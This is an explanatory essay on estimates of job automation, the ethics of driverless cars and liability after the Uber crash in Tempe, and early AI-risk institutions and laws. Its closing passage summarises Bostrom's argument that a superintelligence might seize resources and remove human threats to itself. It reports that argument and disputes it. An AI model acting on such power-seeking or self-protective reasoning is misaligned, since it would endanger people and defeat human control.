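A program called a Gaussian process classifier then learned how the nine numbers went with the labels. It gives each occupation a hidden score *f* and assumes that occupations with similar numbers have similar scores. A job that closely resembles several jobs labelled 1 gets a high *f*, and one unlike any labelled job gets an *f* near zero. A standard formula turns the score into a probability:

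P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*)).

A score of zero gives a probability of 50%, and higher scores approach 100%. The method can learn, for instance, that dexterity matters only in jobs that need little negotiation, which a simple weighted sum of the nine numbers could not capture.

To check the program, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled jobs and tested it on the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. Given a random pair of jobs, one labelled automatable and one labelled non-automatable, the program ranked them correctly about 89% of the time, compared with 83% for the weighted sum. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were right, because the test compared the program only with the researchers' own judgements.

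They applied the program to 702 occupations, which covered 138 million American jobs in 2010, and called an occupation "high risk" if its probability of automation was at least 0.7. High-risk occupations held 47% of the jobs, medium-risk occupations 19%, and low-risk occupations 33%.

| Occupation | Label given by hand | Probability | Counted in the 47%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants and auditors | 1 | 0.94 | yes |
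| Waiters and waitresses | 0 | 0.94 | yes |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 1 | 0.89 | yes |
| Heavy truck drivers | none | 0.79 | yes |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 1 | 0.69 | no |
| City and intercity bus drivers | 1 | 0.67 | no |
| Software developers (applications) | none | 0.042 | no |
| Registered nurses | 0 | 0.009 | no |

The count of jobs at risk used the program's estimates even where they contradicted the judgments of the people who trained it. It includes every waiter in the country, though they thought waiters were safe. It leaves out all delivery drivers, whom they thought replaceable, because the estimated probability for that job fell just below the cutoff.

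Google's car helped persuade Frey and Osborne that computers were no longer confined to routine work, but driving jobs contributed little to their estimate of jobs at risk. Heavy truck drivers held about 1.5 million of the roughly 65 million high-risk jobs, or just over 2%. Most of the rest were in offices, shops, restaurants and factories.

### Objections to the method

The economists Michael Coelli and Jeff Borland examined these steps one at a time in *Behind the headline number* (2019) and found that the labels were the weakest. The labellers gave accountants a 1, although accountants' O\*NET tasks include interviewing workers and advising management. They also had to assume that enough data existed, yet gathering information is an important part of many skilled jobs. Coelli and Borland suspect that experts generally overrate their own field, and the researchers may have done so too.

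Coelli and Borland also found that the probabilities contradict the theory. Jobs that need more manual dexterity should be harder to automate, since dexterity is one of the three bottlenecks, but across the 702 occupations they tend to have higher probabilities. The share of jobs at high risk also depends on an arbitrary threshold. Using numbers of employees only, Coelli and Borland got 64% with a threshold of 0.5, 48% with 0.7 and 31% with 0.9.

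Frey and Osborne wrote that they had not tried to estimate how many jobs would disappear, which would depend on wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public acceptance. They also said that they had looked only at the jobs technology destroys, not those it creates. But they wrote that high-risk jobs could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two" and that truck driving would soon be automated, so readers had some reason to take the 47% as a forecast.

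### Autor and Polanyi's paradox

Autor, one of the three economists behind the 2003 theory, replied to the new pessimism in August 2014 at a central bankers' conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He started from a remark that the philosopher Michael Polanyi made in 1966: "We can know more than we can tell". Polanyi's example was driving, a skill he said no theory of the motor car could replace. Autor named the problem Polanyi's paradox. People do many things without being able to state the rules they follow, and programmers can't write a program for a task without knowing its rules.

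He argued that engineers have two ways around it. One is to simplify the surroundings until the machine no longer needs the skill. Robots fit windscreens on assembly lines, where every car arrives in the same position, but people replace broken windscreens. In warehouses using the Kiva system, which Amazon bought in 2012, robots carry whole shelves across a flat floor to workers, who handle all the goods.

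Autor put the Google car in this category. He compared it to a train on invisible tracks because it looked as adaptable as a human driver but relied on maps that people had prepared by hand.

Autor's account of Google's reliance on maps contradicts Brynjolfsson and McAfee, who had written that Google succeeded without taking any shortcuts. Autor was closer to the truth about the maps, though he said less about the software that tracked moving cars and pedestrians, whose positions no map could supply. His point also gave drivers less reassurance than it seemed to, because a taxi company only needs a car that can drive in a particular city, as Waymo's taxis now do.

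The other way to get around the paradox is machine learning, in which the program infers the rules from examples. Autor asked how one might teach a computer to recognise a chair. A list of features fails, because some chairs have no legs or no back, and a looser list lets in tables. A program trained on thousands of labelled pictures does better, but it may still miss that a chair is something built for sitting on. A traffic cone looks somewhat like a chair, and a person rules it out by imagining sitting on it.

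His evidence that such programs were unreliable included Watson's answer of "Toronto" to a clue about U.S. cities. He reported that some researchers expected more data and computing power to solve this problem, while others thought programs that learned from examples would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions. The first group has been proved right about language. Driving has given the second group more support, since rare situations have been the main obstacle for driverless cars.

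Autor's economic argument was that writers on automation count the work that machines take over but forget the work that they make more valuable. This argument does not depend on what machines can do at a given date. Farming employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, and no farmer in 1900 could have named the industries that would employ the rest. Autor also noted that business spending on computers and software fell from almost 5% of US output in 2000 to 3.5% in early 2014, whereas a wave of automation should have raised it. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the same money bought more computing over time.

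Other economists worried more about technology's effect on pay than on jobs. In a February 2014 poll of leading American academics, which Autor cites, 88% agreed that automation had not historically reduced employment. But 43% agreed that technology was a central reason why typical wages had stagnated, while 28% disagreed.

### Counting tasks instead of occupations

Frey and Osborne had treated each occupation as either entirely automatable or not. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries*, objected that even high-risk occupations contain many tasks that are hard to automate. They used a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which adults report what they do at work. After estimating how these reported tasks were related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, they calculated a separate probability for each worker and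 found that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk.

A later OECD study, by Nedelkoska and Quintini in 2018, used the same survey and estimated that 14% of jobs were at high risk on average across countries. The OECD's figure for the United States is 10%.

Kitchen work shows how the two approaches part ways. Frey and Osborne gave food preparation workers a probability of 0.87. That is above 0.7, so out of every 1,000 such workers they counted all 1,000 as high risk. In the OECD's version, each worker's own tasks decide. Someone who spends the day peeling vegetables may land above the line, while someone who also deals with customers and trains new staff may land below it. According to OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), the share above it among food preparation assistants was 50.1%, or about 501 of the 1,000. This was the highest share of any occupation,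 so nearly every group that Frey and Osborne counted whole shrank by at least half. (The OECD's category is a little different and averages many countries, so the comparison is approximate.)

The lower estimates draw on data about what people actually do at work, but Coelli and Borland found that much of the gap comes from how coarsely those data classify occupations. The survey data that Arntz and colleagues used sort workers into only 39 broad groups. If one group contains two equally large occupations, with automation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the survey answers don't distinguish them, the model can do no better than give everyone in the group 0.5. The average risk stays the same, but the share of workers above 0.7 falls from half to none, even though no one's job is any safer.

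Frey and Osborne later raised a different objection, that machines seldom copy a job task by task. Electric lighting abolished the lamplighter's job without a machine that could carry a ladder to each gas lamp. Adding up the tasks that a machine could do would have made lamplighters look safe. Both sides rely on judgements about technology, and the task-based estimates start from probabilities based on Frey and Osborne's own judgements. The range from 9% to 47% is better evidence of how much the results depend on the method than of how many jobs are at risk.

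### What happened to the "high-risk" jobs

If the estimates were useful, the jobs they rated as risky should at least have grown more slowly than others. The OECD's 2021 brief tested this for 21 countries between 2012 and 2019, using its own task-based estimates. Employment rose in every country, and countries with more jobs at risk did no worse than the rest. But employment in the riskier half of occupations grew by 6% on average, compared with 18% in the safer half. *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021), the working paper behind the brief, adds that this slower growth did not lower the employment rate of people with little education relative to others, largely because their number had fallen.

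The estimates ranked occupations fairly well, though with odd exceptions. Food preparation assistants, the group at highest risk, had the second-fastest job growth of the 38 occupations. Drivers and operators of mobile machinery ranked sixth for risk, and their numbers still rose, but by less than the average.

Coelli and Borland tested Frey and Osborne's own probabilities against American employment from 2013 to 2018. With *p* as an occupation's probability of automation, the best-fitting line was

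growth in employment (%) = 13.0 − 6.6*p*.

An occupation certain to be automated would therefore have grown by about 6%, and one with no risk by 13%. Frey and Osborne would expect riskier occupations to grow less, but the line explains only about 2% of the differences between occupations. Once Coelli and Borland took account of whether a job was routine and whether it was manual, the effect of *p* shrank to −2.7, with a margin of error that included zero. The new probabilities added no measurable predictive power beyond that of the 2003 categories.

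Some of the misses were large. Personal care aides, who help elderly and disabled people at home, had a 0.74 probability of automation, but their number nearly doubled in those five years, from 1.14 million to over 2 million, because an ageing population needed them. Five years is a short test, however, since Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" runs to 2033.

Writers on the Google car mentioned truck drivers more than any other group of workers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.5 million employed drivers of heavy trucks in 2010, 1.8 million in 2018 and a little over 2 million in 2023. Regular deliveries by driverless truck began only in 2025, so automation could not have reduced these numbers.

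Taxi drivers had a harder decade because ride-hailing companies brought in large numbers of new drivers. Most of the new drivers were self-employed, so government counts of employees missed them. Frey and colleagues found that the hourly earnings of existing drivers fell by about 10% when Uber entered an American city. Satellite navigation had made knowledge of the streets less valuable, which opened the job to more people rather than eliminating it.

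Driverless taxis are starting to matter for drivers' jobs in a few places. In its record month, Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day in California. If a full-time driver completes 20 trips a day, a rough assumption, that is the work of about 2,550 people. Well over a million Americans drive for ride-hailing companies, many of them part-time, so the national effect is still small, but the effect is probably not small in San Francisco, where many of Waymo's California rides take place.

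### What Frey and Osborne changed their minds about

Ten years after their estimate, Frey and Osborne reviewed it in the light of ChatGPT. *Generative AI and the Future of Work* opens by recalling the excitement of the early 2010s, with Watson's win as its first example. By 2023, writers were using Watson and driverless cars to evoke that period. A news feature in the NZ Herald introduced the original study by saying that Watson had "just" won and that test versions of driverless cars were on the roads for the first time. The study actually appeared more than two years after the quiz match, and driverless cars had been in traffic even longer.

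Frey and Osborne conceded that computers could now do creative work that recombines existing ideas, as well as many on-screen social tasks that they had thought safe in 2013. They still thought that people would keep work that depends on meeting face to face, on original ideas, or on handling objects in untidy places. They expected automated driving to stay mainly in places such as harbours, mines and warehouses, because companies would accept a chatbot's invented reference more readily than a driverless car's mistake. However, Waymo already runs a paid driverless service in ordinary city traffic.

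Their technical forecast did worse. They suggested that language models might not get much better than those of 2023, because developers were running out of text to train on. The growth in METR's time horizons since then shows that they were wrong.

The 2013 study's ranking has also held up poorly for high-skilled jobs. The study gave software developers a 0.042 probability of automation and mathematicians 0.047, because both jobs need creative intelligence, and concluded that automation would mostly threaten low-paid work. AI's progress is now easiest to measure in software. Before ChatGPT, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2021) had already matched advances in AI between 2010 and 2015 with the abilities that jobs require, and found the most progress in abilities used for non-routine thinking. This left white-collar occupations heavily exposed.

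Goldman Sachs estimated in March 2023 that generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, pictures or code, could automate the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs. Like the 47%, this figure describes what technology might do, not how many jobs will be lost. In trials that Frey and Osborne cite, programmers with an AI assistant finished a set task 56% faster, and customer service agents who used AI became 14% more productive. Beginners gained most in both cases, so Frey and Osborne expected the first effect to be lower pay for skilled workers, as newcomers caught up with them, rather than mass unemployment.

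Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson, with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, reported in August 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to the least exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen. The timing is consistent with an effect from ChatGPT, but technology companies also cut hiring after interest rates rose in 2022, and the comparison can't fully separate the two.

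In Denmark, by contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and found that chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours worked through 2024. They could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. The two results are compatible if employers first stop hiring beginners, without changing existing workers' pay or hours. Both studies cover workers who used much weaker systems than those of late 2026, so their results may not hold over the next few years.

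## Experiments on the moral choices of driverless cars, and who answers for a crash

Besides economists, philosophers and psychologists also studied driverless cars, because a driverless car's mistake can kill someone. A human driver who must choose between two harms reacts in an instant, but engineers write a driverless car's software months or years earlier, so somebody may have to decide in advance whom the car will endanger.

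### The essays of 2012 and 2013

Specialists in machine ethics were working on such questions before Google announced its cars. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen published the book *Moral Machines* in 2008, and Gary Marcus used the same title for a New Yorker essay in November 2012. Marcus imagined a car on a bridge when a school bus carrying forty children veers into its path, and asked whether the car should swerve and risk its owner's life. He predicted that within two or three decades driverless cars would be so much safer than human drivers that driving oneself would be immoral. From then on, he wrote, it would "no longer be optional for machines to have ethical systems".

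The journalist John Pavlus disagreed in MIT Technology Review. Experientia's *Morality, the next frontier in human-computer interaction* quotes his reply that the real problems were "practical issues of product and interface design", and that designers, lawyers and consumers would settle them without philosophers.

A year after Marcus, the philosopher Patrick Lin made the fuller case in his Atlantic article *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*. He started from the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people would divert it, but many would refuse to push a large man in front of it to save the same five, so they must care about more than the number of deaths.

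Lin expected readers to object that a car would almost never face such a choice. He replied that programmers have to tell a car what to do in every foreseeable situation, however rare. They also have time to think, so they bear more responsibility for a bad outcome than a driver who swerves by reflex.

### Approving of a car and buying one

The psychologist Azim Shariff and the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan were working in Abu Dhabi in November 2012, the month of Marcus's essay. According to Lester's *A study on driverless-car ethics offers a troubling look into our values*, they first met in person inside a driverless car. With the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon, they later surveyed the public on questions like Lin's. Their paper *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), which Science published the following year, describes six online surveys with a total of 1,928 American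 participants, each paid 25 cents.

In the first survey, 76% of respondents said it was more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved. Approval was weaker but held up when people imagined a relative beside them in the car.

People's answers changed when the researchers asked what they would buy. Participants who had imagined a relative in the car rated their likelihood of buying one that minimised casualties at a median of 19 out of 100, against 50 for one that always protected its passengers. In another survey, participants divided 100 points among several kinds of programming. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as one to buy.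 Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma: everyone gains if all cars minimise casualties, but each person is tempted to ride in one that doesn't.

A government could remove the temptation by requiring every car to minimise casualties. Most participants disliked that idea, and their median likelihood of buying a driverless car fell from 59 without such a rule to 21 with it. The rule could therefore cost lives. Let *h* be the yearly deaths if people do all the driving, *s* the deaths if every car is driverless and protects its passengers first, and *u* the deaths if every car is driverless and minimises casualties. If a share *a* of drivers would switch to driverless cars without the rule and a share *b* with it, the rule costs lives when

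*b*(*h* − *u*) < *a*(*h* − *s*).

If we use 0.59 and 0.21 as rough stand-ins for *a* and *b*, the rule saves lives only if *h* − *u* is at least 2.8 times *h* − *s*. Suppose driverless cars that put passengers first prevented 90% of deaths. Even if cars under the rule prevented every death, *h* − *u* would be only 1.1 times *h* − *s*, so more people would die with the rule than without it.

The purchase figures are the weak point. The surveys took place in 2015, when hardly anyone could ride in a driverless car, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the attitudes might not last. The dilemma also assumes that people buy the cars, whereas a Waymo passenger pays for one trip and chooses neither the car nor its programming.

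### Forty million decisions

In June 2016 Rahwan's group at MIT opened a website, the Moral Machine, that put such dilemmas to anyone who visited. In one, a car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

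Visitors judged 13 dilemmas in a session. One was entirely random, and the other twelve covered six contrasts twice each: gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number of lives. The software also varied at random whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This let the researchers separate nine preferences statistically. For age, they calculated

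Δ = P(spared | young) − P(spared | old),

averaged over everything else that varied, and found a gap of 0.49. Each such dilemma spares one group, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and visitors must have spared the young about three times in four. The preferences for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer and the young over the old were the strongest. Visitors cared much less whether the car swerved or whether the victims were its passengers.

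Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by their scores on the nine preferences. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consisted mostly of Latin America, along with France and some territories it once ruled. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. The Southern cluster had a stronger preference for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for people over pets. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly.

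The visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues say they probably resembled the internet-connected people most interested in driverless cars. The clusters of countries match known cultural groupings, which suggests that the answers were not just noise. But a site that attracts enthusiasts in every country can capture differences between countries and still misrepresent what each population wants.

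### Uncertain outcomes

In every Moral Machine dilemma the car knows exactly who will die. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, had already objected that real driving offers many possible moves with uncertain results. He proposed that software multiply the severity of each possible harm by its probability and add up the products. His example comes from a Google patent, in which a car waits behind a truck that hides the traffic light and could move left to see better:

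| Possible harm | Severity | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car in the left lane hits it from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits it | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| It hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The truck hits it | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| It loses useful sensor views | 10 and 2 | 10% and 25% | 1.5 |

The penalties total 8, so the car should move only if a view of the light is worth more than 8. (A planned right turn would add 50 to the total.) The numbers are only illustrations, but choosing them requires moral judgements, such as that hitting a pedestrian is five times as bad as colliding with an oncoming vehicle.

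Such calculations can also be unfair when there is no emergency. Goodall cites another patent, for a car that travels between a large truck and a small car and keeps closer to the small car because hitting it would do less damage. Over millions of miles, this moves risk from truck drivers to the people in small cars, who never agreed to it.

Others think the dilemmas are the wrong tool. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that using them to validate a car's decisions misunderstands the purpose of philosophers' thought experiments. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* (2019) argues on engineering grounds that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how little the car will know. Tyres have a fixed amount of grip, which braking and steering share. If steering takes 60% of it, at most 80% remains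 for braking, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The argument is a good guide for a single car with working brakes, but it doesn't address how much room to leave a cyclist.

In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) accept that their scenarios are improbable but defend them as a simple version of a real statistical problem. If human drivers kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists, one driving program might kill 15 passengers and five cyclists, and another might kill one passenger and 19 cyclists. Both programs would save 80 lives, but somebody would still have to choose between them. This is a good answer to the objection that the whole subject is imaginary, though they concede that the website's data are only a starting point for solving the problem.

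### "Treat them equally"

A second objection is that visitors to the website could not answer that a car should treat both groups equally. For *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) ran a simpler survey of about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. Half had to choose which group a car should save, and 87.7% of them chose women over men, much as on the website. The other half could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally, and 97.9% of them did so when asked about men and women. Among people given this option, equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

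In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the Moral Machine team pointed out that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection and run a second survey in which the car decided "who to save and who to kill" without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, though 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender.

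The team also had unpublished answers from 585,531 visitors who had set a slider for each preference and could leave it in the middle. These answers confirmed strong preferences for saving the young and people crossing legally. The most common position for gender and fitness was the middle. The answers clearly differed from the dilemma results only on social status, where people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but wanted equal treatment when asked directly.

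The slider evidence is weaker than its size suggests, because each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices, which may have anchored the answer. Both methods found that people want cars to save more lives and to ignore status and gender. The results differ on age, with about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents choosing to treat all ages equally. Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles, which followed a 2017 ethics commission, forbids software to weigh lives by age or other personal characteristics.

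### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed 49-year-old Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from Uber's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

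| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software took her for | Its response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 45 | unknown object | treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | vehicle or unknown object, by turns | predicted no collision |
| 2.6 | 45 | bicycle | predicted no collision |
| 1.5 | 44 | unknown object | planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | bicycle | detected an emergency and held back braking |
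| 0.2 | 41 | bicycle | sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |

The software never classed Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving into the car's path.

The car had enough room to stop. At 44 mph, or 19.8 metres a second, a car that brakes at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared needs

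19.8² / (2 × 7) ≈ 28 metres,

or about 40 metres once the gradual build-up that Uber required is included. Herzberg was roughly 110 metres away when radar first detected her, but only about 22 metres away when the software detected an emergency.

Even then, the car did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking in case a false alarm made the car brake violently, and the software would not brake hard just to soften a collision it could no longer prevent. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. It relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving and for most of the last six seconds. She grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact.

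People made the morally important decisions long before the crash, when they accepted a delay in braking to avoid false alarms and put one person in the car instead of two to watch it. The software never had to choose between lives, and the case is much closer to Goodall's account than to the trolley problem.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

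Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide in September 2020. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors said she had been streaming a television show, while her lawyers said she was reading work messages.

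Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone in Vasquez's position can be expected to react instantly. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react, so she was not blameless. But it also called such inattention a typical effect of watching automation, which Uber should have planned for. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system.

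### Liability when nobody is driving

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves much of that blame to companies. Every vehicle that the government authorises as self-driving must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how it drives. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. A person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but must take over when the car gives proper warning and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If nobody aboard could take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

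The Act also makes it a crime for companies to hide or falsify safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. Its safety target is the standard of "careful and competent human drivers", which is stricter than the average driver with whom Waymo compares its cars. Compensation follows a 2018 law, under which the insurer pays the victim first and can then pursue the manufacturer. The government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027. The new system would probably not have helped Vasquez, because a safety driver supervising an unauthorised test car still counts as its driver.

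American law is more piecemeal. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, Californian officers have been able to issue a notice to the company instead. Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine over its 2023 crash in San Francisco, but the offence was filing a false report with federal investigators, which omitted that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

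Juries have begun to divide responsibility between driver and carmaker when the driver was supposed to be watching the road. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, killed a young woman while its driver reached for a dropped phone. The jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver and one-third to Tesla, and found the company liable for about $243 million, most of it punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In the European Union, new product liability rules cover software in products sold from 9 December 2026 and allow a court to presume a defect when the technology is too complex for a victim to prove one.

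### How much of this concerns general AI

The debate over driverless cars' moral choices has very little direct bearing on strong AI. A driverless car is narrow AI, and the question of whom it should endanger would be the same if nobody ever built anything broader. *“Moral Machines” article in the New Yorker links to SI paper*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Gary Marcus's essay was mainly about cars and robot soldiers. The essay's connection to general AI was a link to a paper from the Singularity Institute, a group that worried about superintelligence.

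By 2020, Awad and colleagues had called the driverless car's trolley problem "the poster child in debates about the ethics of AI". The cars were both a symbol and a cause of this part of the debate, in which Watson had no role, since the essays and experiments would hardly have taken this form without driverless cars.

The dispute over equal treatment matters for general AI because anyone who wants a powerful machine to follow human values must first find out what people value. Large groups of people gave opposite answers about gender depending on whether the survey offered a third option, and a more capable machine would not make their answers more consistent. Herzberg's death is relevant to loss of control because it shows how poorly a person may supervise a system that usually works. It is not evidence about machines that outsmart people, since Uber's software was less capable than an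 ordinary driver.

The liability rules for driverless cars apply least to strong AI. British regulators can hold a car to the standard of a careful and competent driver because driving is a single job with a traffic code and a century of court cases. A system that could do most kinds of intellectual work could not be judged against any single human job.

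## Open letters, institutes, laws and government reports

Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars eight months after Google's announcement. People who draft laws, open letters and founding statements usually give reasons for them. Those reasons are meant to persuade, so they are imperfect evidence of the drafters' motives, but they were written without hindsight. Such documents became more common between 2011 and 2017, and some mentioned driverless cars or question answering.

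### Testing laws in Nevada and California

On 7 April 2011, seven weeks after the last broadcast of Watson's match, a Google lobbyist named David Goldwater presented a driverless car bill to a committee in Carson City. The Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2011) record that he asked members to imagine calling an empty car to the door by phone, and showed them pictures of a Toyota Prius with a sensor on its roof. He mentioned safety and fuel but emphasized jobs and investment, which he thought would go to states that got "the law ahead of technology". When a member asked whether any company had promised to develop the cars in Nevada, Goldwater would not commit to it. Nobody spoke against the bill. Earlier in the same hearing, Goldwater had represented two taxi companies. He later told the Las Vegas Sun that Google had come to Nevada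 after regulatory trouble in California.

Nevada's driverless car bill passed by 36 votes to 6 in one chamber and 20 to 1 in the other, according to LegiScan's *NV AB511* (2011), and became law in June. Its text, in the Nevada Legislature's *Nevada Autonomous Vehicle Legislation*, required the Department of Motor Vehicles to write rules for cars that drive themselves using "artificial intelligence, sensors and global positioning system coordinates". Nevada Revised Statutes' *Artificial intelligence defined* (2011) defines artificial intelligence as using computers to let a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings", a definition that a narrow system easily meets.

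California followed Nevada in 2012. State law had not required a person to drive a vehicle, as the California Senate Rules Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2012) notes, so Google's tests had not broken any such rule. The bill's author, Senator Alex Padilla, cited the 32,885 people who died on American roads in 2010, a federal study that found driver error in nearly 80% of crashes, the prospect of jobs, and Nevada's example. Google was listed as a supporter.

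The California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012) contains a formal finding that driverless cars "have been operated safely on public roads in the state in recent years". Google had logged about 300,000 miles by the time the governor signed it. By Kalra and Paddock's method, that was still far too few to show that the software was safe on its own. The law required test cars to have a licensed driver ready to take over and $5 million of insurance. Before selling driverless cars to the public, a manufacturer would have to certify, among other things, that the cars stored sensor data from the 30 seconds before any collision.

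Google's announcement clearly helped cause both laws, since the company lobbied for them and they dealt with its cars. But the laws cover only vehicles.

### When software counts as the driver

In November 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's driverless car project, asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, how the company could certify a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Federal standards define the driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system", and nobody could sit there in this car. Google suggested that the agency could treat the word "driver" as meaningless for its car, apply it to the software, or treat the front left seat as the driver's position regardless of who sat in it.

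NHTSA (2016) replied on 4 February that it would start by treating the software as the driver. It reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". The Los Angeles Times' *Who's the driver of that Google car?* (2016) reported this as the government being ready to call a computer a driver.

Despite the headlines, that reading did not establish that the car met federal safety standards. The braking standard requires a control operated by foot, so the agency would have to change the rule or grant an exemption for a software driver. Another standard requires warning lights to be visible to the driver. NHTSA agreed that the driver was the software, but it had no test for whether software could "see" a light, so it could not confirm that the car complied. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016)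 quotes the transportation secretary, Anthony Foxx, as saying that manufacturers still had to prove that their cars met federal standards. The agency could decide which rules written for human drivers applied to a machine without asking whether the software understood anything.

### Cambridge, Stanford and Bostrom's book

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University in 2012. Price has recalled that the idea began in a Copenhagen taxi in 2011, when Tallinn told him that in pessimistic moments he thought an AI accident more likely to kill him than cancer or heart disease. Tallinn had become interested in 2009, before both demonstrations, through the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of superintelligence for years.

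Stanford's One Hundred Year Study, known as AI100, followed in December 2014. Horvitz and his wife funded it, and he saw it as a continuation of the AAAI panel. He proposed a new study panel every few years for a century. In his founding memo, he listed loss of control among many topics and asked whether superintelligences "that do not act in accordance with human wishes" were possible and how they might arise.

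Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, quotes Bostrom's summary of his case. First, the earliest superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Second, high intelligence need not come with benevolence. He thought it would be technically easier to build a machine that cared only about calculating the digits of pi than one that valued human welfare. Third, a machine with almost any such goal would have reason to gather unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. People are a possible threat, and they are made of resources and depend on them, so humanity could quickly become extinct.

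People can dispute every step of the argument. GiveWell itself noted that the danger seems to require a system that is both very broad and built to pursue goals, and that narrower tools might change the world first. But no step depends on a machine that existed in 2014. Watson appears in the book's first chapter as history, in a table of games that computers play well.

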